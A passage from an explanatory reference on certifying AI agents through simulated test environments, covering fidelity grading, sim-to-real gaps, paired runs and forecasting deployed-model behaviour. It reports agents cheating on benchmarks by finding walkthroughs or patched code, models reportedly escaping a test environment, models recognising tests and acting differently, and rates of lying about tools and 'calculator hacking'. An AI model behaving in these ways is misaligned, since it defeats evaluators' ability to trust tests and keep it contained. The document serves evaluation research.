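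The developers made these comparisons themselves, and the FDA decided that the simulator was good enough to replace animal trials. In 2013, after this decision, the developers updated the simulator to describe the distribution of glucose levels better.

*The FDA Accepted Uva/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Cobelli, 2022) describes how simulated trials replaced the animal trials that developers used to run before clinical trials. Developers still run clinical trials. Cobelli, who helped to develop the simulator, estimates that the change saves years. MLO's *FDA approves UVA-developed artificial pancreas* describes one system that reached the market this way. The FDA approved it after a large clinical trial, at the end of what Kovatchev called a decade of research.

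The FDA had to decide whether 300 virtual patients were at least as useful a guide to human responses as an animal trial, not whether they could replace real patients. Animals process glucose differently from people, and a laboratory can test only a few of them. For a customer service agent, the equivalent might be to let simulation replace an early trial in which the developer's staff pose as customers. A supervised trial with real customers would still follow.

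| | Driverless vehicles under Regulation No. 185 | Insulin-dosing software |
|---|---|---|
| Reference data | The manufacturer's track and road measurements | Measurements of 204 healthy subjects, then clinical records of people with type 1 diabetes |
| Who checks fidelity | The manufacturer, then the approval authority or a technical service acting for it | The developers, then the FDA |
| What simulation replaces | Some track and road testing | Animal trials |
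| What stays live | Some track and road testing, then monitoring in use | Clinical trials |

### Why an office agent is harder to simulate

Both kinds of software have a narrow task. The insulin software adjusts doses of one drug. A driving system steers, brakes, accelerates and signals within a stated operational design domain. An office agent with a browser and an email account, by contrast, can write to strangers, buy things, change records or open accounts with other services. Its developer would struggle to list everything it might do, let alone simulate the consequences.

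Researchers can also measure how a car or a patient's body responds to the software's decisions. Physics limits how quickly a car can stop, and blood glucose changes gradually after a meal. But the suppliers who answer an office agent's emails are as hard to simulate as the bank's customers in the earlier example.

Failure is also easier to define for these systems than for AI agents. A collision is a failure of the vehicle or of somebody near it, and doctors usually call glucose low when it falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre. If an agent cancels a contract, one manager may think it has saved money while another thinks it has ruined a valuable relationship. The evaluator would have to settle such questions before passing a simulated test could mean much.

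Definitions can cause trouble in road vehicle rules too. In May 2026, Sentient Futures proposed that the UN rules count animals as road users, and some experts questioned whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the draft already listed animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. The experts were therefore disagreeing about marginal cases in a fairly complete list, while nobody has written such a list for most office work.

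The insulin software also has the advantage of receiving only numbers. Given the same readings and history, it will calculate the same dose for a virtual patient as for a real one. An AI agent reads names, web pages and messages, so there is a risk that it will recognize a test and act differently.

A supporter of simulated testing for agents could reply that traffic is also open-ended, yet regulators accept simulated evidence about driving. Streets are full of people who hesitate, break rules and react to what the car does. This is a good answer to the claim that simulation is useless whenever other people are involved. The simulation has to include a realistic range of behaviour, but it doesn't have to predict exactly what each pedestrian will do. The manufacturer can compare that range with recordings of real streets.

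However, pedestrians and drivers can move in only a limited number of ways, and few try to deceive the car. Messages to an agent, by contrast, can contain lies, forged invoices or instructions to ignore its employer. Regulators also accept simulated traffic only alongside track tests, road tests and reporting after approval. The driving example supports using simulation to reduce live trials of agents, but not to eliminate them.

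Regulators are still working out how to assess *end-to-end* driving systems, the driving systems that most resemble AI agents. In these systems, a single AI model does everything from interpreting the sensor data to choosing the manoeuvre. In October 2026, Japan told the UN drafting group that such systems raise particular concerns because their decisions are hard to inspect, their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether these systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

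## Specifying a test environment for an AI agent

Manufacturers of driverless vehicles begin by stating where and in what conditions a vehicle will drive. A certifier of AI agents needs a similar description of the agent's job to judge how closely a simulated test environment matches it.

### Describing the real operation

Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no widely accepted definition of an agent. OpenAI's definition emphasises completing tasks independently, while Anthropic's emphasises a language model directing its own process and tool use. A program that calls one tool on request and a program that pursues a goal through many steps may both be called agents, but they need different tests.

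The certifier can avoid this problem by describing the job instead. For the agent at the bank's customer service desk, an invented description might read:

- tools: the account database, the card system and the refund system
- permissions: the agent can block cards and refund fees of up to $50, but a member of staff must approve a change of address
- users: personal customers who write by chat in English or Spanish, including some who lie about who they are
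- data: account records, the bank's current policies and the customer's earlier messages
- other agents: a fraud-screening agent that can freeze an account in the middle of a conversation
- time limits: a reply within 30 seconds and a decision within one working day

Small differences in this list can matter a lot. If the agent can refund up to $50 in the test but up to $5,000 in live use, the certifier will learn little from the test about the agent's most expensive mistakes. The description should also include a date and the version of each piece of software, much as an FAA certificate names the aircraft's model and engine. Then, when the bank adds a tool, the certifier can see which tests no longer match the job.

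### Five ways to copy it

Researchers have built test environments for code, websites, operating systems, phones, scientific work and games, according to a classification that Lassiter and Bent cite. Few real jobs match any of these exactly, so the certifier usually has to decide how to build or adapt a test environment for the job.

The cheapest test environment is a scripted benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with prepared data and an automatic score. Every agent faces the same tasks, so results are easy to compare and repeat. But developers can tune their agents to those tasks, and the answers may leak. NIST, the US government's standards institute, found agents solving hacking challenges by looking up walkthroughs online. It describes a similar risk with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix old bugs in real software. NIST had given the agents internet access to install the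 packages they needed, but this also let them look for newer versions of the software with the bug already fixed. Cutting off the internet would stop the cheating but make the test less like a programmer's real work.

A second option is to have a language model imitate the tools. The evaluator gives the model a description of a tool, such as a refund system, and the model writes a plausible response to whatever the agent sends. The evaluator can imitate hundreds of tools this way without building any of them, including tools that would be dangerous to connect to an agent under test. But the imitation has no real database behind it, so it may show an account as open three steps after the agent closed it. It may also accept a badly formatted request that the real system would reject.

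Language models can also play the customers. The evaluator gives each simulated user a goal, some facts and perhaps a temperament, and the user then replies to the agent's messages. The evaluator can reuse the same customer a thousand times, making it angry in one conversation and dishonest in the next. The main doubt is whether simulated users behave like real customers, who may leave out the important fact or give up halfway.

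Replayed traffic avoids that doubt at first, because the messages come from real customers, with their spelling mistakes and the true mix of requests. However, a recording cannot respond to the agent. If the clerk in the recording asked for an account number and the agent asks for a postcode, the customer's next message will still give the account number. Replay is therefore most useful for opening messages and for decisions that need no further conversation. The bank would also have to protect the personal details in the recordings.

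The most faithful copy of the tools is a second installation of the live system, with its own data and no connection to real accounts. A refund in the copy changes the balance as it would in the bank, and the evaluator can reset everything afterwards. The copy is expensive to keep up to date, and no customers use it. It needs strong isolation because a capable agent may escape. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

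A certifier can combine these methods. For the bank, a reasonable choice would be a copy of the live system and simulated users who begin with real customers' opening messages. Language models could imitate outside services that the bank cannot copy. The certifier would then need to check each part separately.

### Four places where the copy can differ

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, offer a way to organise those checks. They borrow it from robotics, where engineers have long trained machines in simulation and watched them do worse in the real world. The gap for a given agent is

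gap = score in simulation − score in the real setting,

with the same measure of success in both. An agent that resolves 95 percent of simulated cases and 85 percent of real ones has a gap of 10 percentage points.

The *Markov decision process*, a standard mathematical description of acting step by step, helps locate the source of the gap between simulation and reality. At each step the agent observes something and takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward. Simulation and reality can differ in any of these four elements.

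*Observation* is what reaches the agent. Most benchmarks for tool use assume that people write in English, but many real users don't. In experiments that Liu and colleagues cite, agents' error rates rose from 13.5 percent in English to 28.5 percent in Chinese with GPT-5, and from 5.5 to 46.5 percent with Qwen3-Next-80B. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in Chinese where the software accepted only English. A language model imitating that software might well have understood the Chinese value and let the mistake pass. Newer models may do better, but the size of the gap between languages is hard to predict. All five models tested made fewer errors in Igbo, a Nigerian language with far less written material online, than in Chinese.

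*Action* is what the agent can do. A test environment may offer ten distinct tools, whereas a real company often has several that overlap. The bank might have a current refund tool and an old one with nearly the same name. Liu and colleagues suggest testing for this by adding a tool with the correct tool's name but an empty or wrong description of its inputs. An agent that chooses by name alone will sometimes pick the wrong one.

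*Transition* is how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Simulated tools tend to return complete results immediately, while real ones time out or return half a record. Suppose the bank's refund system pays a customer and then times out before confirming the payment. An agent that has only seen tools clearly succeed or clearly fail may send the request again and pay the customer twice. Evaluators can add such failures to the simulation and vary how often they occur.

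*Reward* is how the evaluator scores the result. Many benchmarks count only correct answers, but the bank also cares about time and money. One agent may find the right answer with a single search, and another with 40 searches that each carry a fee. Liu and colleagues propose giving agents several tools that do the same job at different costs, some of them hidden, to see whether the agents notice the differences.

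The paper says that simulation and reality often differ most in the transition, but it cites tool-use experiments in which changes to the reward hurt performance most. Both can be true, since a small difference may hurt performance more than a large one. However, the paper is a research agenda and gives figures only for the language mismatch, so its four parts are more useful as a checklist than as a guide to which gaps will be largest.

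The parts can also interact. During an outage, the bank's tools fail just as worried customers start writing in, so a test that adds one problem at a time may be too easy. Errors in the simulation may also cancel out. Unusually patient simulated customers could raise an agent's score while a missing tool lowers it, leaving the overall gap between simulated and real performance close to zero. The FAA guards against a similar coincidence by asking for more than a matching lift-off speed.

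### When an AI model plays the world

A copy of the bank's software follows the same rules as the original, and engineers can compare the two directly. A language model that plays the customers is harder to check, because it learned its behaviour from data and nobody has written down how it will react. Robotics researchers face the same difficulty with *world models*, AI systems that predict how the surroundings will change after each action. Some world models for driving generate video of the road ahead, so that engineers can test a driving system without a car.

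In ordinary simulation, engineers use a trusted simulator to test an untrusted system. When the simulator is a world model, it is itself an untested AI system. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) argues that a world model's developer should therefore have to validate it before anyone accepts its results as safety evidence. The paper proposes five levels, each of which requires the one below. The last column of the table applies these levels to a simulated bank customer and is only an illustration.

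| Level | What the developer has to show | For a simulated bank customer |
|---|---|---|
| L0, generation quality | The simulated world looks realistic | The messages read like real customers' messages |
| L1, action-robust | Different actions lead to different results | The customer reacts differently to a refund and a refusal |
| L2, envelope-declared | Reactions match reality within stated conditions and for a stated time, and the simulator detects and refuses anything outside them | The match holds for ten messages about cards and fees, and the simulator rejects a test about mortgages |
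| L3, failure-attributable | Evaluators can trace a failure at or beyond the boundary to the simulator or to the system under test | Evaluators can tell bad advice from a customer who forgot their own story |
| L4, verdict-transfer-validated | Success in simulation predicts success in reality within the stated conditions | Agents that help simulated customers also help real ones |

Results from a simulator at L0 or L1 do not count as evidence. A verdict is valid only from L2 up, within the declared limits, and counts as safety evidence only at L4.

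Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista (2024) and Epona (2025). They used 400 clips of real driving and commanded each model to continue the drive with one of eight types of manoeuvre, such as a curve or a stop. Another AI system then identified the car's manoeuvre and path from the generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from real video, standard measure (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
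| Distance from real video, measure more sensitive to motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Share of videos that showed the commanded manoeuvre | 33% | 54% |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Time before the average error exceeded half a lane | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista looked more realistic but followed commands less well, so choosing by appearance would have meant picking the worse simulator for testing a driving system. Such a test depends on the simulated world responding correctly to what the system does. If the system brakes but the simulated car carries on, the simulator has caused the resulting crash.

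A comparison of two models can't show how often a model is realistic but unresponsive, or the reverse. Vista and Epona also differed in design, training data and size, and the researchers used published videos for Vista but generated Epona's themselves. Still, one clear case is enough to show that a realistic appearance doesn't guarantee a correct response. Even Epona followed barely half of its commands, and both models were poor at starting and stopping. Neither experiment tested the central part of L2, because Oefinger and colleagues compared the videos with the commands and not with the physics of a real car. They add that no general method yet exists for declaring a world model's limits and reliably detecting when a test crosses them.

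The explanation for why world models fail applies to simulated customers too. A driving model learns mostly from recordings of ordinary human driving, which show very little of what follows a strange manoeuvre, but a system under test may attempt one. Similarly, records of bank chats show how customers react to trained staff. They contain few reactions to an agent that invents a policy or sends the same apology six times, which is the behaviour a certifier most needs to test.

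The top level may be too weak for a regulator, because it requires a correlation between simulated and real results. Suppose three agents score 99, 97 and 95 percent in simulation and 80, 75 and 70 percent with real customers. The correlation is perfect, and the simulator ranks the agents correctly. But if the bank requires 90 percent, all three pass in simulation and fail with real customers. The certifier would also need to know how far the simulated scores are from the real ones.

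### Existing standards

The FAA allows a flight simulator's lift-off speed to differ from the aircraft's by up to 3 knots. As of December 2026, no standard appears to set a similar tolerance for how closely an AI agent's test environment must match reality. Most of the published guidance covers how to run and report an evaluation.

The closest US document is AI 800-2, a draft that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST released in January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as voluntary guidance for evaluating language models and agents, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. The announcement does not mention fidelity tolerances. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons asked the centre to address evaluation for certification, since insurers and regulators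 increasingly rely on such results.

The centre has since been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Reuters's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). President Trump had ordered that AI be renamed "super intelligence", Dinner reports in *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026), and newer titles therefore use "SI". In one of these, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), NIST invites comments until February 2027 on a draft about *uplift*, the extent to which AI helps people do things they could not do as well without it.

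Other NIST projects deal with neighbouring problems:

- NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organisation's own goals. It covers agents, but an organisation chooses its own tests and measures.
- NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three aims: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. The fidelity of test environments is not among them.
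- In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a closed testbed that scores AI models on data their developers have never seen. This prevents developers from training on the test, but hidden data can be just as unrealistic as public data.

The UK AI Security Institute mainly contributes methods and software. Its *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions the institute's new Engineering Playbook and reports that institutes from several countries met in Seoul to discuss topics including unsolved problems in evaluating agents. Their joint guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), says evaluators should reflect real conditions of use "as far as is practical". Tests of a customer-facing system, for example, should resemble real use in interaction style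 and task difficulty. But the guidance leaves agent evaluations and sandbox configuration to other documents.

It also cites the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires evaluations to demonstrate *external validity*, meaning that their results carry over to real conditions. This comes nearest to a fidelity requirement, but the code does not specify how closely a test must match real conditions.

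It is less clear whether the formal standards bodies cover test environments for AI agents. In 2025, NIST published an outline for a general standard on AI testing, intended to fit with current and future standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. A certifier should check the latest drafts of these standards before assuming that they don't cover test environments.

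A single tolerance for all agents would make little sense. A one percent error in account balances would be unacceptable at a bank, but it would hardly matter if simulated customers complained one percent too often. Standards bodies could more usefully agree on how to compare a simulation with the real system and let each sector set its own tolerances.

### An illustrative profile for a bank's test environment

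A certifier could record the results in a profile based on the new European grading of flight simulators. The profile below is this reference's own illustration, and no regulator uses it. It adapts the meanings of the four European grades. S (specific) means a feature matches this bank's desk on a stated date. R (representative) means it matches desks at similar banks. G (generic) means it is plausible, but nobody has compared it with a real bank. N (none) means the feature is missing.

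| Part | Feature | Grade | Basis for the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Chat format | S | The bank's own chat software |
| Observation | Account records | R | Invented accounts in a mix typical of similar banks |
| Observation | Honest customers | R | Simulated users, compared with chats at similar banks |
| Observation | Dishonest customers | G | A language model with instructions to lie |
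| Observation | Spanish-speaking customers | G | Machine translations of English chats |
| Action | Tools | S | The same software versions as the live desk |
| Action | Permissions | S | The same refund limit and approval rules |
| Transition | Changes to accounts | S | A copy of the live database software |
| Transition | Timeouts and errors | R | Failure rates from similar systems |
| Transition | Fraud-screening agent | N | Not connected |
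| Transition | Customers' later reactions | N | The simulation ends with the chat |
| Reward | Compliance with policy | S | An automatic grader, checked against the bank's reviewers |
| Reward | Cost and delay | G | Assumed prices and waiting times |

The certifier would next list the minimum grade that each kind of test needs. Tests of refunding a mistaken fee might need an S for tools, permissions, account changes and compliance with policy, and an R for honest customers. This environment meets all these minimums, so the results could earn credit for English-speaking customers. Tests of detecting a stolen identity might need at least an R for dishonest customers and for the fraud-screening agent. The environment has only a G and an N for these, so even a perfect score on those tests would earn no credit, no matter how faithful the refund system is. The bank could still use the tests to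 find faults.

Each grade would need to be based on a measurement. For account changes, the evaluator could send the same 1,000 requests to the copy and to dummy accounts on the live system, and award an S only if at least 995 produced identical records. For customers, the evaluator would do better to compare simulated and real reactions, because asking staff whether the simulated messages look genuine would test only L0. Suppose 22 percent of real customers ask for a manager after a refusal and 2 percent after a refund. If the tolerance is 5 percentage points, simulated customers who do so 20 and 4 percent of the time would pass. Simulated customers who do so 12 percent of the time in both cases would fail, even if every message sounded authentic. These numbers are invented, and a regulator would need some knowledge of how much customers' behavior varies from month to month to choose real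 ones.

The grades would also go out of date at different speeds, because the bank knows when it updates its software but may not notice when its customers change. The certificate should therefore give each row its own expiry date, and the rows about people should expire soonest.

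## Measuring whether a simulated pass holds in live use

Even after grading every part of the bank's test environment, a certifier may not know whether an agent that passes there will also pass with real customers. The direct way to find out is a *paired run*, in which evaluators run the same scenario in simulation and in the real setting and compare the verdicts. Researchers have done this for driverless cars, household robots and smart homes, but rarely for office agents. The closest evidence for office agents comes from studies that replace simulated customers with people, or that compare a forecast of a model's bad behaviour with how it behaved after release.

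### Two measures of agreement

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, define two measures for paired runs. *Verdict fidelity* is the probability that the simulated and live verdicts agree:

verdict fidelity = P(simulated verdict = live verdict).

*False clearance risk* is the probability that a case passed in simulation fails in the real setting:

false clearance risk = P(live verdict = fail, given that simulated verdict = pass).

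Both apply to one stated property, such as "the customer receives the right refund", and to one stated mix of scenarios.

Suppose the bank runs the same 200 cases in two test environments, A and B, and on the live desk. The numbers below are invented.

| | Environment A | Environment B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass in simulation, pass live | 172 | 162 |
| Pass in simulation, fail live | 16 | 26 |
| Fail in simulation, pass live | 0 | 10 |
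| Fail in simulation, fail live | 12 | 2 |
| Gap between simulated and live pass rates | 8 points | 8 points |
| Verdict fidelity | 184 ÷ 200 = 92% | 164 ÷ 200 = 82% |
| False clearance risk | 16 ÷ 188 = 8.5% | 26 ÷ 188 = 13.8% |

The pass rates alone don't distinguish A from B, because the agent passes 94 percent of cases in each. Of all cases, 14 percent fail live. A pass in A lowers that risk to 8.5 percent, while a pass in B leaves it almost unchanged, so the bank learns almost nothing about any particular case from B. A false clearance risk is therefore hard to interpret without the overall failure rate.

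Verdict fidelity can also mislead. An environment that passed every case would match the live verdict 86 percent of the time, which is better than B, while detecting no failures.

Sometimes an evaluator can't reach a verdict, perhaps because a log is missing. Zhan and colleagues leave such pairs out of both measures but publish how many there were. Without that count, an evaluator could improve the figures by quietly dropping unfavorable cases.

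*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compared simulated driving tests with runs on a real track. Of the track runs that simulation had classed as safe or marginally safe, 93.3 percent were safe, which gives a false clearance risk of 6.7 percent. Simulation predicted failure in eight runs, and five of them failed, one with a collision. Simulation and track results agreed much less on distance than on whether a run was safe. One test had a minimum distance of 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres on the track, and repeated track runs of another ranged from 3 to 14 metres. Some of the disagreement between simulation and reality therefore comes from variation between live runs, so evaluators need to repeat some live runs before they attribute it to the simulator.

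### Lights that went out late

Zhan and colleagues carried out paired runs in a real home, taking the simulated verdicts from SimuHome, a public smart-home simulator. In the home, software switched real lights on and off while a camera monitored them. The researchers first checked that the camera could distinguish a lit lamp from an unlit one, and they discarded sessions in which daylight made it unreliable. They then sent each command and checked the result after a set delay, sometimes as short as 0.05 seconds.

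The simulator passed all 240 trials. Whether the real lights passed depended on what the researchers checked.

| Check | Live failures in 240 trials | False clearance risk |
|---|---|---|
| Result when the system reported the command complete | 240 | 100% |
| Light's state according to the software, after the set delay | 20 | 8.3% |
| Light's state according to the camera, after the set delay | 42 | 17.5% |
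| Final state, once the light had settled | 0 | 0% |

Every light eventually reached the right state, but always after the system had reported completion. The camera also recorded 42 lights that were briefly in the wrong state.

The 42 failures in 240 trials give an exact 95 percent confidence interval of about 12.9 to 22.9 percent for the underlying failure rate. That interval assumes independent trials, and these were not fully independent because the researchers reused the same two lights. The camera recorded failures only when the command was to switch a light off, and only at delays of up to a quarter of a second, so more trials at longer delays would have lowered the rate. The 17.5 percent figure is specific to these lights and this test plan and can't be taken as the failure rate of smart homes.

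Treating a command as complete too early is harmless when a light takes a quarter of a second to go out, but it could matter at the bank. Suppose a customer reports a stolen card and the agent says the card is blocked as soon as the card system accepts the request. If the block takes 20 seconds to reach the shops, the thief has time for one more purchase. The agent would still pass in a simulator where every command takes effect at once. The certifier therefore has to specify what to check and when. In SimuHome, waiting three seconds before the check raised one agent's success rate with lights from 44 to 62 percent.

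The researchers also let an AI agent choose the commands. All 32 trials failed at reported completion, 12 failed according to the camera, and none failed once the light had settled. Agents make paired runs harder because they may not do the same thing twice. Two custom-built agents followed the planned scenario in only 52 to 88 percent of simulated runs, though one reached 100 percent after the researchers changed its model and the service that ran it. An evaluator who compares only the matching runs will have cleaner data but will miss the runs where the agent did something unexpected, which are probably the ones a regulator cares about most.

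Zhan and colleagues then repeated the light test in an office and a second home, with 200 trials in all. They found no false clearances at reported completion, in the reported state or in the settled state. The cameras there could not time events of less than a second, so the brief failures remain untested. The software at these sites reports a change only after the device has confirmed it. The false clearance risk at completion went from 100 percent to zero because of this software detail, which the simulator did not model. One bank could not safely use another's figure, even for the same agent.

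### Why a second simulator did not help

Requiring a pass from a second, independent simulator added little protection when Zhan and colleagues tried it on 160 of the trials, using another public simulator, S5-HES. The two simulators gave the same result in every case that both could simulate, and both passed lights that failed in the home. Requiring both to pass lowered the false clearance risk on the camera check from 18.75 to 17.5 percent, but only because S5-HES can't represent a delay of 0.05 seconds and so returned no result on a quarter of the trials. Because simulator developers tend to simplify the same things, the FAA seems wise to require flight data about a new aircraft, whatever other simulations predict.

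Earlier paired runs were more useful than a second simulator. The researchers calculated past failure rates for each combination of check, type of command and set of devices. They used these rates unchanged to predict failures in a new arrangement where a door sensor switched on a lamp. They scored the forecasts by *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a constant forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25.

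In the larger of two rounds, this forecast scored 0.088 (lower is better), against 0.200 for a simpler one that ignored the type of check. It beat the simpler forecast in all 11 sessions across both rounds. Treating every pass as 99 percent safe scored 0.317, worse than always saying 50 percent. However, a table of how quickly each device had responded in the past scored 0.034 and beat this forecast in seven of that round's eight sessions. The evidence comes from 132 trials in one home, and the passes under test came from a software copy of the home's control system instead of SimuHome. Past failures predict new ones, which is encouraging, but a regulator could not yet rely on a particular method of prediction.

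### People in place of simulated customers

Unlike the lights in a flight simulator, customers can get impatient or forget their order numbers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how much the customer matters in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a widely used test in which an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop and a language model plays the customer. They had 451 people in the United States play the customers in the same 165 tasks with the same agent, then compared these people with 31 simulated users.

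The researchers scored each simulator out of 100 for its likeness to people, averaging six parts. Four parts compare how simulated and human users talk, share information, ask for clarification and react to errors. The other two compare the agent's success rates with each group and the ratings each group gave the agent. The best simulator, built on DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when the researchers compared them with one another, so 92.7 is a fairer ceiling than 100.

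The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of tasks with people but in up to 77.8 percent with simulated users. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people, apparently because the models were easier customers. As a simulated user, GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people, and only 1 percent of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent for people. In one task, which involved returning an air purifier, the simulated customer gave a name and postcode in a full sentence and finished in three turns. The person typed fragments, had trouble identifying the order and took eight turns.

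Zhou and colleagues don't report false clearance risks, but the average success rates they report imply a minimum. If 77.8 percent of cases pass with simulated users and only 63.6 percent pass with people, then at least 14.2 percent of cases must pass in simulation and fail with people. The false clearance risk for that simulator is therefore at least 14.2 ÷ 77.8, or about 18 percent, leaving aside sampling error. It would be higher if some cases failed in simulation but passed with people.

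Better simulated users are hard to make. Four models trained specially to imitate people made the agent look worse than real people did, probably because they followed the task's instructions poorly. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration, but its likeness score on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty roughly twice as often as people did.

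An average can also hide errors in both directions. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) gave people 18 τ-bench shopping tasks, chosen by how often an agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. On tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, the agent succeeded with 31 percent of US participants. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 percent of the time in simulation, it succeeded with 39 percent. Part of this is probably luck, because an agent that fails all five attempts has often been unlucky as well as weak, and would do a little better on a fresh attempt even with the same simulated user. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the differences between groups of people. The agent succeeded with 51 percent of speakers of Standard American English and 39 percent of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's average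 error was also larger for the second group, at 20 percentage points compared with 12. A bank would need a separate estimate of its false clearance risk for each large group of customers.

Seshadri and colleagues also tested the same agent with different models playing the customer, and its success rate ranged from 67 to 76 percent. A developer who could choose the customer model could raise the agent's score by several points without improving the agent, so the regulator should choose that model or require results with several customer models.

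The verdicts can also be wrong. τ-bench passes an agent if the database ends up in the expected state and the agent has given the customer the required information. Human customers judged 71 percent of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33 percent of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Sometimes the customer is the better judge, for instance when the agent has found a different but acceptable solution. But a customer may also be happy with a refund that breaks the bank's rules. If the bank uses the same faulty check in simulation and on the live desk, the verdicts may match even though both are wrong.

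### Forecasting a new model's behaviour from old conversations

OpenAI has tested a method that doesn't need simulated users, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations with an older model and remove details that identify the user. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then labels each reply for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about tools or producing disallowed sexual content. The share of bad replies is the forecast for live use. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

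This comparison is looser than a paired run because it matches overall rates rather than individual verdicts, but it uses more data. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. These are some of their results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Real rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
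|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The first three forecasts are impressive, particularly the one that lies about tools would triple. The fourth predicted a large fall when there was a rise, and the fifth was 21 times too low.

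The researchers compared the method with OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In the 13 cases where a behaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92 percent) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54 percent). Three of the six misses for the difficult prompts concerned extremism. None of the models gave extremist replies to those prompts, so the test could not predict a change. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the gap was smaller, with the simulation correct in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

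The simulation did not beat the much simpler assumption that each behaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. Its forecast was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average error on the researchers' chosen measure was no lower (p = 0.66), largely because of the two bad misses in the table. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the work, puts more weight on behaviours that changed by at least 1.5 times, and the simulation's forecast was better for 8 of those 11. A regulator most wants to know about these changes, but nobody can tell before a release which behaviours they will be, so the regulator would have no sure way to know whether to believe a forecast of change.

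The timing of the forecasts is a smaller weakness. The researchers registered predictions before GPT-5.4's release, then improved their method and registered new ones afterwards. They had not yet looked at the real results, so they could not have fitted the new forecasts to them, but these forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

### Tracing the errors to the environment

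Calculator hacking is when a model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. To find out why the forecast was so low, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 in their simulation on real users' conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. They also compared GPT-5.4's simulated replies in old conversations with those in new ones, which showed how much the change in users' requests mattered.

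The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software that generated the simulated replies, which differed from the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed the problem.

A certifier could copy this check without running extra live trials. Before using the bank's test environment to judge a new agent, the certifier could run the current agent through it on recent cases. If the environment can't reproduce the error rates that the bank already sees on its live desk, the certifier has little reason to trust its forecast for the new agent. Flight simulators undergo a similar check each year, when they are tested against their stored aircraft data.

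The same project produced some of the best evidence on evaluation awareness. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to say whether a conversation was real or a test. It judged 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones, and between 98.9 and 100 percent of conventional tests to be tests. They also searched the model's written reasoning and found remarks about being in an alignment evaluation in 0.018 percent of real conversations, compared with 1.2 to 26.8 percent of conventional alignment tests. More general reasoning about oversight appeared in 0.12 percent of real conversations and in up to 76 percent of conventional tests. The rates for simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones on all three measures. Reusing real requests therefore seems to solve much of this problem for chat, at least while models' written reasoning accurately reflects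 what influences them.

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate, because an old conversation doesn't show how a tool would have responded to a new request. Williams and colleagues studied this using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. One model simulated the tools' responses, and a second model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to identify the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave the first model the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The error rate rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

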